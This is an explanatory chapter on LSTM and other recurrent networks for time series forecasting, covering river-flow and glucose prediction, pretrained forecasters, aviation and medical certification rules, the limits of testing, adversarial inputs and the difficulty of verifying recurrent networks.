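A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a river's daily flow or a shop's weekly sales. The usual task is to forecast its next values. From about 2017, several leading forecasting systems included LSTMs, and one of these systems supplies flood forecasts for over 80 countries. On general benchmarks, large pretrained networks have since overtaken networks trained for a single task. Most of these pretrained networks are Transformers, which compare the items of a sequence directly with one another instead of carrying a memory, but some are recurrent.

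### From a record to training examples

One long record yields many training examples. In *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026), an LSTM with 256 units learns to predict a river's flow from the previous 30 days of weather and other data. Moving this 30-day window forward by one day gives the next example, so ten years of daily data give about 3,600. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, so a random split would put near-copies of the training examples into the test set. The test data should therefore come from a separate period.

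The data also have to be put on a common scale. A large river can carry thousands of times as much water as a stream, so without scaling, errors on the river would dominate the loss. Practitioners usually subtract the mean from each input and divide by the standard deviation, computing both from the training period. Pretrained forecasters are applied to series that were not in their training data, so they compute the scale from the history of each new series.

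Covariates are other series that help predict the target. If the target is a patient's glucose level, heart rate is a covariate known only up to the present, while the time of day and scheduled insulin doses are known in advance. A forecaster trained on the true future values of a covariate will do worse in operation if it gets only estimates of them.

Many forecasters output a probability distribution instead of a single number. The network might output a mean and a spread, which define a bell curve, and training then raises the probability that this curve gives to the value that actually occurred. Another option is to output quantiles. The 90% quantile is the level that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. To learn the quantile $q$, the network minimises the pinball loss

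$$\rho_q(y, \hat y) = \max\big(q\,(y - \hat y),\ (q - 1)(y - \hat y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the actual value and $\hat y$ the prediction. Suppose $q$ is 0.9 and the prediction is 100. An actual value of 110 costs 9 and an actual value of 90 costs only 1, so the average loss is lowest when about a tenth of the outcomes lie above the prediction. This holds for data like the training data. On new data the outcome may exceed the predicted quantile far more often, unless a separate method adds a coverage guarantee.

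### Feeding forecasts back in

During training the whole series is available, so the network can receive the true previous value at every step, a method called teacher forcing. In operation the true values end at the present. To forecast more than one step ahead, a one-step forecaster trained on true values has to use its own inaccurate forecasts as inputs.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Take a forecaster that uses only the latest glucose value, and suppose that from a true value it always predicts 1 unit too high. Suppose also that raising its input by 1 raises its prediction by $a$. The error after $k$ steps is then

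$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + 1 = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{k-1}.$$

With a reading every five minutes, the errors are:

| Value of $a$ | After 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 21.4 | 88.5 |

All three forecasters would score equally well on a test of one-step forecasts. Only the first is a contraction, and its error levels off. A recurrent network also passes errors forward through its hidden state, so its behaviour is harder to predict than this formula suggests.

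Several forecasters avoid the loop. TiRex, a pretrained recurrent forecaster, treats future values as missing data instead of taking its own predictions as inputs. According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), this makes its long forecasts more stable. Google's TimesFM used to forecast one block of values at a time. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, report that the new version forecasts the whole horizon in a single pass, partly to avoid accumulating errors. The distant future is still hard to predict, but each forecast now depends only on measured and planned inputs, which also makes a specification easier to write.

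### Sales, demand and the M4 competition

Neural networks took a long time to become competitive in forecasting. The M4 competition of 2018 tested methods on 100,000 series, with no covariates. According to Uber's *M4 Forecasting Competition*, pure machine-learning methods did worse than standard statistical methods such as exponential smoothing, and even worse compared with combinations of those statistical methods. Exponential smoothing keeps a running level $\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1 - \alpha)\ell_{t-1}$, where $y_t$ is the latest value and $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1. A gated recurrent unit makes the same update if its gate is fixed and its candidate is the latest value.

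The winner, by a solid margin, combined the two approaches. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes a system that trains smoothing formulas and LSTMs together. The formulas estimate the level and seasonal pattern of each series, the program divides these out, and the LSTM forecasts what is left. Each series has its own smoothing parameters, but many series share the network's weights, so a short series can benefit from patterns in the others.

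Amazon's *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) relied even more on sharing, with one recurrent network trained on many related series, such as the demand for different products. The paper reported accuracy improvements of around 15% over the best existing methods. DeepAR outputs a bell curve or, for data such as sales counts, a negative binomial distribution (*The DeepCAR Method*, 2023). A product's training windows can start before its first sale, with zeros filling the gap.

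DeepAR feeds its forecasts back into the network. *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2020) describes the procedure, which is called ancestral sampling. The program draws a random value from the predicted distribution for the next step, gives it to the network as if it were a real observation, draws the following value, and continues to the end of the forecast period. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible futures, and their spread shows how uncertainty builds up. A systematic error is harder to spot this way because, if every prediction is 1 unit too high, all the sampled futures drift upwards together.

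### Rivers and floods

Water can take months to reach a river if it falls as snow or soaks into the ground, so predicting a river's flow requires a long memory. Traditional hydrological models represent snow, soil and groundwater explicitly, and hydrologists fit the parameters to each river basin. These models do much worse when many basins share one set of parameters. In *Towards learning universal, regional, and local hydrological behaviors via machine learning* (2019), Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues trained one LSTM on 531 basins in the United States. Its inputs were five daily weather variables and 27 fixed characteristics of each basin, such as soil and vegetation. The network outperformed traditional models, including those fitted to each basin separately.

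The standard score in this field is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat y_t - y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average observed flow. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that always gives the average scores 0. Kratzert and colleagues used a version of this score as their loss. It divides each basin's squared errors by roughly the variance of its flow, so that wet basins with large flows do not dominate the training.

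Most of the world's rivers have no gauge to supply training data. *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins* (Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested an LSTM on basins it had not trained on. The LSTM's median score was 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the US National Water Model and 0.64 for a traditional model that, unlike the LSTM, had 15 years of daily flow data from each basin.

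*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 5,680 gauges around the world. Its forecaster has two LSTMs with 256 units each. The first processes the past 365 days of weather. Small transfer networks convert its final cell state and hidden state into starting values for the second, which runs through the next seven days using weather forecasts. The forecaster does not feed its flow predictions back in, but errors in the weather forecasts still affect them. It outputs an asymmetric Laplace distribution for each day, which has a sharp peak and two unequal tails. The final forecast is the average of the medians from three separately trained copies.

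For floods of a size expected once in two years, the LSTM system did better than GloFAS, the European Commission's global flood system, at 70% of gauges. For ten-year floods, it did better at 49% of gauges and at least as well at 76%. On average, its forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day. The comparison favoured GloFAS, because its results included some gauges and years used to calibrate it, while the LSTMs were tested only on gauges and years they had not trained on.

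Reliability was still modest in absolute terms. Nearing and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were correct with the share of floods that the system caught. A system that catches 21% of floods and is right in 21% of its warnings would score 0.21. For five-year floods, the LSTM system's average score ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. GloFAS's averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.32.

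### A good average and a bad extreme

Flood warning is a safety task, and the most important inputs hardly ever occur in the training data. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained 64-unit LSTMs on 196 catchments in Switzerland. The LSTMs' median score was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a hybrid in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a traditional model. But the LSTM alone could never predict a flow above 73 mm per day, measured as a depth of water over the whole catchment, even though the training data contained a flood of 183 mm per day.

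This ceiling exists because the entries of an LSTM's hidden state stay between −1 and 1. If the readout has weights $w_i$ and a bias $b$, then for any input whatsoever

$$\hat y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i h_i \le b + \sum_{i=1}^{64} |w_i|.$$

The inequality holds for all inputs and for any length of time, so it would count as a certificate for the specification "the output never exceeds 73". An engineer might want such a limit in a controller, but in a flood forecaster it means the network will underestimate the worst floods, those above 73.

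Baste and colleagues also replaced the rainfall on 201 days of heavy rain with amounts that Swiss meteorologists expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. As the storms grew, the LSTM predicted that a smaller share of the rain would reach the river, but the hybrid did not. The LSTM did this partly because its cell states saturated and partly because its gates kept the extreme rainfall from entering the cell state, through the same mechanism that protects memories from noise. More units and more varied training data helped but gave no guarantee. The test left temperature and other weather inputs unchanged, so some of the combinations may have been unrealistic, though the ceiling does not depend on them.

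*HydroTuring* (2026) tests hydrological models on physical rules that should hold in any catchment. One of the models tested is a publicly released LSTM from the same line of work as the flood system of Nearing and colleagues. Of the 37 tests, 26 did not apply to it, mostly because they need quantities such as evaporation or soil water and the network outputs only river flow. It failed 6 of the remaining 11. When the tests added 526 mm of rain to the largest storm, only 35 mm ran off, although the simulated soil could hold no more than 320 mm. After two years without rain, the predicted river still flowed at a nearly constant rate. In another test, adding a storm reduced the predicted flow on a later day.

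The network did pass the test that a storm must not affect the flow before it arrives. A network that processes its inputs forwards in time cannot break this rule, so this result holds for all inputs, not only the tested ones. The failures are harder to interpret. The tests use an invented catchment, and an adapter has to supply some of the network's usual inputs, so a failure may mean only that the network was far from its training data. As a group, traditional models did about as well as the AI-based ones, passing 76% of the tests that applied to them compared with 74%. Five of the AI-based models were versions of a network that conserves water by design. All five balanced the water budget almost perfectly, but each failed between two and six other tests.

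### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

Several newer designs avoid the LSTM's step-by-step training by making the gates and the new content depend only on the current input. The update then takes the form

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + b_t,$$

and a program can compute all the $a_t$ and $b_t$ at once. It can also merge two steps into one:

$$h_2 = (a_2 \odot a_1) \odot h_0 + (a_2 \odot b_1 + b_2).$$

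Merging two steps gives a result with the same form as a single step, so the merged pairs can themselves be merged. A graphics processor merges many pairs at once and can process 10,000 steps in about 14 rounds. This would not work if the update were wrapped in a tanh, because two nested tanh functions do not simplify into one.

The minLSTM applies this idea to the LSTM with as few changes as possible. Its gates and candidate no longer depend on $h_{t-1}$, and the tanh functions, the output gate and the separate cell state are gone. The two remaining gates are scaled to add up to 1:

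$$h_t = \frac{f_t}{f_t + i_t} \odot h_{t-1} + \frac{i_t}{f_t + i_t} \odot \tilde h_t.$$

State-space models use a similar update, taken from control engineering, where engineers have long described machines by a state that changes linearly. Early versions used the same $a$ at every step, so how much of the state they kept could not depend on the input. Mamba, a selective state-space model from 2023, computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the current input and sets $a_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned negative number. If $A = -1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and a step size of 3 keeps only 5%. The step size also scales the new content, so it acts as both a forget gate and an input gate.

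These designs are less flexible, because the existing memory can no longer influence how a layer treats the next input. In the parity task from the previous section, for example, the network must flip its stored answer at every 1. A single layer whose $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 can keep, fade or overwrite a value, but it cannot flip one. Stacking layers recovers some of this ability, but the layers in between are nonlinear, so a linear state update alone does not make the whole network easy to verify.

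The xLSTM, which Hochreiter's group introduced in 2024, comes with two types of cell. The mLSTM cell stores a matrix instead of a vector, and its gates ignore the previous hidden state, so it can train in parallel. The sLSTM cell's gates still use that state, so it has to train step by step. In place of the sigmoid, its input gate uses an exponential function, which has no upper limit. The cell divides its content by a running total of the gate values:

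$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad n_t = f_t \odot n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \frac{c_t}{n_t}.$$

The ratio $c_t/n_t$ is a weighted average of everything the cell has stored. Suppose the average is 0.2 with a total weight of 1, the forget gate is fully open, and a new value of 0.9 arrives with an input gate of $e^3$, or about 20. The average rises to 0.87, so a single important input can outweigh a long history.

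In language models, these layers mostly work alongside attention, the mechanism Transformers use to compare items. Jamba, released by AI21 Labs in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. The Mamba layers' memory stays the same size however long the text gets, and the attention layers can look up exact wording that this memory may have lost.

### Pretrained forecasters

Each forecaster above learns from data for its own task. A pretrained forecaster, often called a time series foundation model, learns once from a huge collection of series and then forecasts new ones without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Amazon's Chronos-2 is a Transformer with 120 million parameters. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, is also a Transformer, with 330 million parameters, and was trained on more than a trillion time points. TiRex consists of sLSTM cells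 and has roughly 30 million parameters. Its successor, described in *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026), alternates sLSTM and mLSTM cells along time and uses attention to connect different series.

A common benchmark is GIFT-Eval, which has 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. Thierry and Rochet (2026), in *TW3Cast*, computed the standings for 14 September 2026, including their own system, TW3Cast. It chooses among fine-tuned copies of pretrained forecasters. The two entries above it are multi-step systems that use agents or language models. The table gives each entry's accuracy rank, averaged over the 97 combinations.

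| Entry | Design | Position out of 130 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE with Synapse | agentic system | 1 | 14.9 |
| TW3Cast | selects among several models | 3 | 19.4 |
| Toto 2.0, fine-tuned | Transformer | 23 | 33.8 |
| TiRex-2 | recurrent, with attention across series | 36 | 44.2 |
| Chronos-2 | Transformer | 44 | 47.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Transformer | 57 | 53.5 |
| TiRex | recurrent | 60 | 58.4 |

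TimesFM-3 is stronger than its predecessor in this table. Jain and Sen report that it ranks first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval and two other benchmarks. An outside comparison of seven pretrained models supports this. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) varied features such as trend and seasonality in the benchmark data, and TimesFM-3 was the most accurate on at least five of the eight features in every test suite. They also warn that developers tune their models to fixed public test sets, and that a single score does not show which kinds of change a model can follow.

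The ranks make the differences look larger than they are. *Reverso* (2026) lists errors relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last season. The error is 0.705 for TimesFM-2.5, which has 200 million parameters, 0.716 for TiRex, and 0.706 for the recurrent model Reverso, which has 2.6 million parameters. Chronos-2 scores 0.698, or 0.720 in a version that had not trained on related benchmark data. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) found no statistically significant difference on GIFT-Eval between a plain Transformer and three leading models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. On this evidence, accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer recurrence or attention.

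Task-specific networks have fallen behind on general benchmarks. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) tested their model on the 100 tasks of fev-bench, most of which involve several related series. The model beat every network trained for the individual tasks, including DeepAR. TiRex-2 beats Chronos-2 on about half of these tasks, though its average score is slightly lower.

Predicting river flow is an exception. Ansari and colleagues found that, on 1,582 German catchments, Chronos-2 had a median Nash–Sutcliffe score of 0.68 without further training, while a specialised group of LSTMs scored 0.90. Chronos-2 matched the LSTMs only after fine-tuning on the German data, but it did so as a single model and without information about soil or elevation. The LSTMs' advantage therefore came from training on the right data rather than from recurrence itself.

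### Where a small LSTM still fits

A pretrained Transformer is fast enough for most purposes on a server. Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in less than a second on a mid-range graphics processor, and it can also run on an ordinary processor. A battery-powered medical sensor has much less memory and computing power. The 64-unit LSTM with two inputs from the previous section has 17,152 parameters in its update, which take up about 69 kilobytes in standard single precision, compared with about 480 megabytes for the parameters of Chronos-2.

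LSTMs and Transformers also differ in how much computation they need for new data. The small LSTM needs about 17,000 multiplications per reading and stores 128 numbers between readings, both on the first day and after a year. Podest and colleagues point out that a Transformer needs more computation per new block of data as the history grows, even when it stores earlier results for reuse. Designers therefore limit the length of the history. Chronos-2, for example, accepts up to 8,192 past values, or about 28 days of five-minute glucose readings.

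Large recurrent models also need only a constant amount of computation per time step. Podest and colleagues ran TiRex-2 on a stream of 32 million time steps, about 4,000 times the longest history in its training, and its errors did not grow. The stream was artificial and its statistical pattern never changed, which made it an easier test than data from a patient or an ageing machine. TiRex-2 also processes data in blocks of 32 steps. With a reading every five minutes, a block takes 2 hours and 40 minutes to fill, whereas a small LSTM can update its forecast after every reading.

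## What do safety rules demand, and why is testing not enough?

A small LSTM can run inside a medical sensor or on an aircraft's computer, but an authority has to approve that equipment first. Authorities want evidence that the software does what it should and stays safe when sensors fail or conditions worsen. Aviation has some of the most detailed rules for such evidence, but they were designed for software written by people. Several organisations are now adapting them to trained networks.

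### How airborne software earns approval

Engineers who build conventional flight software write down what the system must do and link each requirement to the tests that check it. They also examine what happens when equipment fails or inputs are invalid, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. Suppose a warning must appear when the oil pressure has been below a limit for three seconds. A reviewer can find the lines of code that count the three seconds, and a tester can hold the pressure below the limit for 2.9 seconds and then for 3.1. Code that no requirement explains counts as a possible fault.

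Safety rules demand more evidence when a failure could do more harm. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sorts software into five levels by the effect of a failure. At level A, a failure could destroy the aircraft. At level C, it would significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload, and at level E it would not affect safety. Tests for level C must execute every statement in the program. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

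A trained network fits this procedure badly. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the mismatch. Existing rules rely on designs that people make for other people to check, and on source code that reviewers can trace to requirements. In machine learning, a training program produces the detailed design. No engineer chose the values of the 17,152 parameters in the update of the 64-unit LSTM from the earlier sections, and no single parameter carries out a requirement. Counting the statements that tests execute doesn't help either, because an LSTM runs the same few lines of matrix arithmetic at every step, and one test executes all of them.

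Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that current standards fall short because the basis of development has shifted from requirements to data. An oversight may now be a type of flight missing from the training set rather than a missing requirement.

### The draft standard for learned components

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to close this gap. Its standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to the August 2025 presentation, which describes the seventh draft, the first issue covers only non-adaptive models from supervised offline learning, meaning models that learn from examples with known answers and stop learning before they enter service.

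The draft also limits how critical the model's job may be. Developers must first analyse what a failure could do, and they cannot use the standard if the analysis gives a level more severe than C. SAE International and EUROCAE describe this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. A second edition is meant to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

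After a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, the committee planned to publish the first issue of ED-324 in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

The presentation does not mention recurrent networks. It restricts models by how they learn and how much harm they could do. A trained LSTM is non-adaptive in the ordinary sense because its weights stay fixed, even though its hidden state changes at every step. Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have already applied the draft to an LSTM. Their work shows how one prospective applicant understands the draft, but the committee could still add conditions for models with memory.

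### NASA and the European regulator

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) advised the US aviation regulator on behalf of NASA. They focused mainly on static feedforward networks that learn offline from labelled data. They recommended that developers show, among other things, that their data are representative and accurate, that the model copes with disturbed and unexpected inputs, and that it still performs well after conversion into software for the aircraft. They did not say how much of this evidence is enough.

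Most of that evidence would be equally relevant for an LSTM, which would also need evidence about its memory, such as how long a bad reading can affect the output and whether the cell state stays within bounds during long operation. Unrolling turns an LSTM that always runs for the same number of steps from the same starting state into the kind of feedforward network NASA had in mind, but it doesn't help with an LSTM that runs continuously.

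The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning its guidance into rules, and published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). An LSTM trained on labelled data falls within that description. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) acknowledged that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, and that this behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

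On 3 June 2026 the agency published a new draft of its concept paper, which sets out its technical guidance. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules, and advanced automation that does not require a person to be present (EASA, 2026). The binding rules are further behind. In September 2026 the trade publication AVweb reported that the comment period on the November proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until formal rules exist, EASA can refer to its concept paper in individual approval projects.

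### Cars and medical devices

ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. In *Towards Functional Safety Compliance of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bacciu, Carta and colleagues (2021) consider it unsuitable for developing systems based on recurrent networks. They propose that engineers first measure how robust the network is to disturbed inputs, then add safety measures in the rest of the car, with stronger measures for a less robust network. Finally, engineers would test the complete system under a companion standard, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as errors in interpreting images from a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to both standards.

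Medical rules such as IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical software, also require more evidence when the possible harm is greater, for conventional programs and trained networks alike. A manufacturer may want to retrain a glucose forecaster as new patient data arrive. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration completed in December 2024, the manufacturer can describe such changes in its original application, along with the tests that each new version must pass. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. However, a certificate for the old network would not cover the retrained one, because it applies only to particular weights and retraining changes them. The manufacturer would have to run the verifier again for every update.

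### An LSTM that estimates a helicopter's weight

Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their own weight, so it is currently estimated with a deliberately pessimistic sum of the airframe, crew, fuel and payload. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes an LSTM that estimates the weight during takeoff. The paper assumes level C and follows DO-178C and the draft ED-324 from the requirements to tests on two aircraft processors. The network receives 14 measurements, including speed, altitude and engine power, twice a second for 25 steps, which makes 350 numbers.

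Two design choices make the memory much easier to handle. The program sets the hidden state and cell state to zero before each window, so nothing from earlier in the flight can affect the estimate. The engineers also replaced the cell's activation functions with a clamp, which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. Each step can then add at most 1 to the cell state, so it cannot exceed 25 by the end of the window. The reset is possible because the estimate concerns a single event. A glucose forecaster that must account for an insulin dose from three hours ago could use the same reset only if every window were long enough to contain the dose.

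Valot and colleagues found no obvious formula for calculating an aircraft's weight from the measurements, so they could not specify the correct output for each input. Instead, they required the mean error to be below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. On 2,110 test samples, it was 1.9%. They then drew 10,000 random resamples from the test errors to see how much the mean could vary by chance, and found with 99% confidence that it was below 2%.

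A low average error does not rule out large errors on individual takeoffs. A mean of 1.9% could come from errors of 1.5% on 98 takeoffs out of 100 and 20% on the other two. A crew would rather have a rule such as "the estimate is never more than 5% off". That rule does not fit the form of specification described in the first section, which sets a condition on the input and a condition on the output, because the true weight is neither an input nor an output. The true weight may not follow from the inputs either, since a heavier helicopter in a helpful wind might produce the same readings as a lighter one in still air. To prove the rule, someone would need a model of the helicopter's physics and would have to trust that model.

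Other requirements for the same network have an exact mathematical form. One is that, for every possible input, the smallest change the number format can represent must alter the scaled output by less than 0.001. Valot and colleagues measured this on sampled inputs and calculated a 99% confidence limit. Their result is good evidence about inputs similar to the samples, but the requirement covers every input. Another requirement is that no intermediate result can overflow the number format on the aircraft's computer. They proved this by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

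They also required the installed network to give exactly the same outputs as the trained one. Of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, eight met this requirement on the test data. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single operations, which round differently. Switching to strict arithmetic removed the discrepancy. As Szász and colleagues warned, rounding differences like this can make the network in service behave differently from the one that was verified.

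The intended operating conditions also need a specification. Valot and colleagues define them by setting lower and upper limits for each measurement at every step, and a separate check marks the estimate as invalid when an input falls outside them. For sequences, such limits are very loose. If speed can be anything from 0 to 90 metres per second, the limits permit a helicopter to go from standstill to full speed in half a second. A proof for all permitted inputs has to cover this impossible flight, and may fail because of it. Tighter limits would need rules about how each measurement can change between steps and how the measurements depend on each other.

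### How many failure-free hours are enough?

Testing might still seem sufficient if there is enough of it. Suppose that each trial is independent and fails with probability $p$. The probability that all of $n$ trials succeed is then $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure probability that is still plausible after a perfect record, set this equal to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

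If the true failure probability were above $3/n$, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests. This is what "95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$" means. For the helicopter, 2,110 test takeoffs without a dangerous error would show only that such errors occur on fewer than about one takeoff in 700.

The same calculation works for hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. Guidance for large aeroplanes gives target rates for failures of different severity:

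| Worst effect of a failure | Usual software level | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying without a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |
| Hazardous | B | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,420 years |
| Major | C | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years |

The targets apply to whole systems, and DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software. A backup that fails independently can make the target for each part less strict. Even so, nobody can test a new component for three billion hours before it enters service. But a fleet of 300 aircraft could collect 300,000 hours if each flew for 1,000. The draft standard's limit at level C therefore restricts learned components to targets that operating experience can at least approach, although the committee does not give this as its reason.

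The same arithmetic applies to ordinary flight software, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Airliners still fly with level A software because the industry does not rely on tests alone. Reviewers also read the design, trace each requirement into the code and look for code that has no purpose. Most of this additional evidence is missing for a trained network, so tests have to provide more of the evidence than they do for conventional programs. A certificate could replace some of what is missing.

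A perfect record also shows less than the formula implies. One failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. Retraining resets the count to zero, because new weights make a different function. The trials must resemble actual use, including rare and dangerous situations. The Swiss flood forecasters in the previous section scored well overall but could not predict the largest floods.

Memory also means that the failure rate may not be constant, because an hour that starts from a fresh state is a different trial from the hundredth hour of continuous operation. For example, an LSTM's cell state might grow slowly and saturate after five days. Testers could run the network on 30,000 flights of ten hours each, resetting it before every flight, and collect 300,000 failure-free hours. Those tests would never reach the saturated state that would occur if an operator left the equipment on for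 a week.

### The same reading after a different past

A tester of a feedforward network chooses an input and checks the output. A recurrent network's output also depends on earlier inputs, so the tester has to choose a whole input history. In the small LSTM cell worked out earlier, an input of 0 leaves the hidden state at 0.452 if the previous input was 1, and at 0 if the cell has received only zeros. This dependence is desirable in a glucose forecaster, because a reading of 120 should lead to different forecasts when the level is rising and when it is falling.

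The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If each reading can take $m$ values, there are $m^T$ histories of $T$ readings. A glucose sensor that reports whole numbers from 40 to 400 has 361 possible values. Two readings give 130,321 histories, which a computer can test in moments. The 12 readings taken in one hour give about $5 \times 10^{30}$ histories, which would take more than 100 trillion years to test at a billion per second.

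Most of these sequences could never occur in a patient, but excluding them still leaves far too many to test. If each reading could only rise by a fixed amount, fall by that amount or stay the same, a day of 288 readings would still allow about $10^{137}$ different sequences. A hospital archive of a million recorded days would cover a tiny fraction of these, and the recordings would resemble one another because most days are ordinary.

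A network responds to later inputs in the same way after any two histories that lead to the same hidden state, so testing states instead of histories would take far fewer tests if the network had only a few states. But the small LSTM's memory consists of 128 numbers, and testing just two values of each would mean $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, combinations. The tester also doesn't know which of them can occur. A failure matters only if an allowed history can reach that state, but one such failure may be enough to cause an accident. Many proof methods therefore calculate an over-approximation of the set of reachable states and check all of it at once.

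### Small changes that testing misses

Networks can behave very differently on similar inputs. Experiments have shown this with adversarial inputs, which someone alters on purpose to cause a mistake. Passing a test is therefore less reassuring, because the network may still fail on a similar input.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type on recurrent networks in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Their LSTM classified film reviews as positive or negative. They unrolled the network, calculated how its decision depended on each word, and replaced the words whose change would move the decision most. On average, changing about nine words in a 71-word review was enough to make the network misclassify it, and the method succeeded on every review they attacked. The new words did not have to make sense in context, so a human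 reader would often notice the changes.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's recurrent speech recogniser, by altering recordings in ways that a human listener would find hard to notice. Mozilla had reported that DeepSpeech got only 6.5% of words wrong on a standard test of clear speech. Carlini and Wagner searched for a faint sound that, when added to a recording, would make DeepSpeech transcribe a sentence of their choice. They succeeded every time, with altered recordings that were more than 99.9% similar to the originals. The attack required full knowledge of the network's weights and worked only when DeepSpeech received the altered file directly, not when a loudspeaker played it.

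Ordinary test sets rarely reveal such failures, and a simple calculation helps explain why. Suppose that an output depends on 350 inputs, as in the helicopter's network, and that an error of size $\varepsilon$ in any one of them moves the output by $w\varepsilon$, up or down. In the worst case all the errors push in the same direction, and the output moves by $350\,w\varepsilon$. If the errors have random directions, most of them cancel out, and the typical movement is only

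$$\sqrt{350}\;w\varepsilon \approx 19\,w\varepsilon.$$

Fewer than one random test in three million would move the output by more than $94\,w\varepsilon$, about a quarter of the worst case. With $n$ inputs of equal importance, the worst case is $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical one, so a longer history makes random testing less informative. Real networks are not linear and usually give recent inputs more weight, but an attacker can still use their gradients to choose the direction of each error.

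Some sensor errors are systematic. A blocked air-pressure tube or a miscalibrated glucose sensor shifts every reading in the same direction for hours, and if the network's weights happen to have matching signs, the errors add up instead of cancelling. Random noise would line up in the worst way only by an extraordinary coincidence, and nobody is likely to adjust a helicopter's 350 readings by hand to fool its weight estimator, so for many products the typical case may matter more than the worst case. Engineers can test for the systematic faults they think of, but their list is never complete. A local robustness certificate covers every pattern of errors up to the stated size, whatever the cause.

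Adversarial search is a useful addition to random testing because it targets inputs that are likely to cause errors, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks and compared them with the networks, finding mistakes on short inputs even in networks with perfect test scores.

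## How hard is it, in principle, to verify a recurrent network?

When a search for a counterexample fails, a verifier still has to determine whether one exists. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires, sets limits on any verifier. For a fixed number of steps, every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. If the number of steps is unlimited and arithmetic is exact, no program can give the right answer for every recurrent network. Both results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

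### Reachability and the classes of hard problems

We can state many verification questions as reachability problems, in which we check whether any allowed starting state can lead to a forbidden state within $T$ steps. For an insulin controller, the forbidden states might be those in which the dose exceeds a safe limit. A starting state that leads to a forbidden state is a counterexample, and a proof that no such starting state exists is a certificate.

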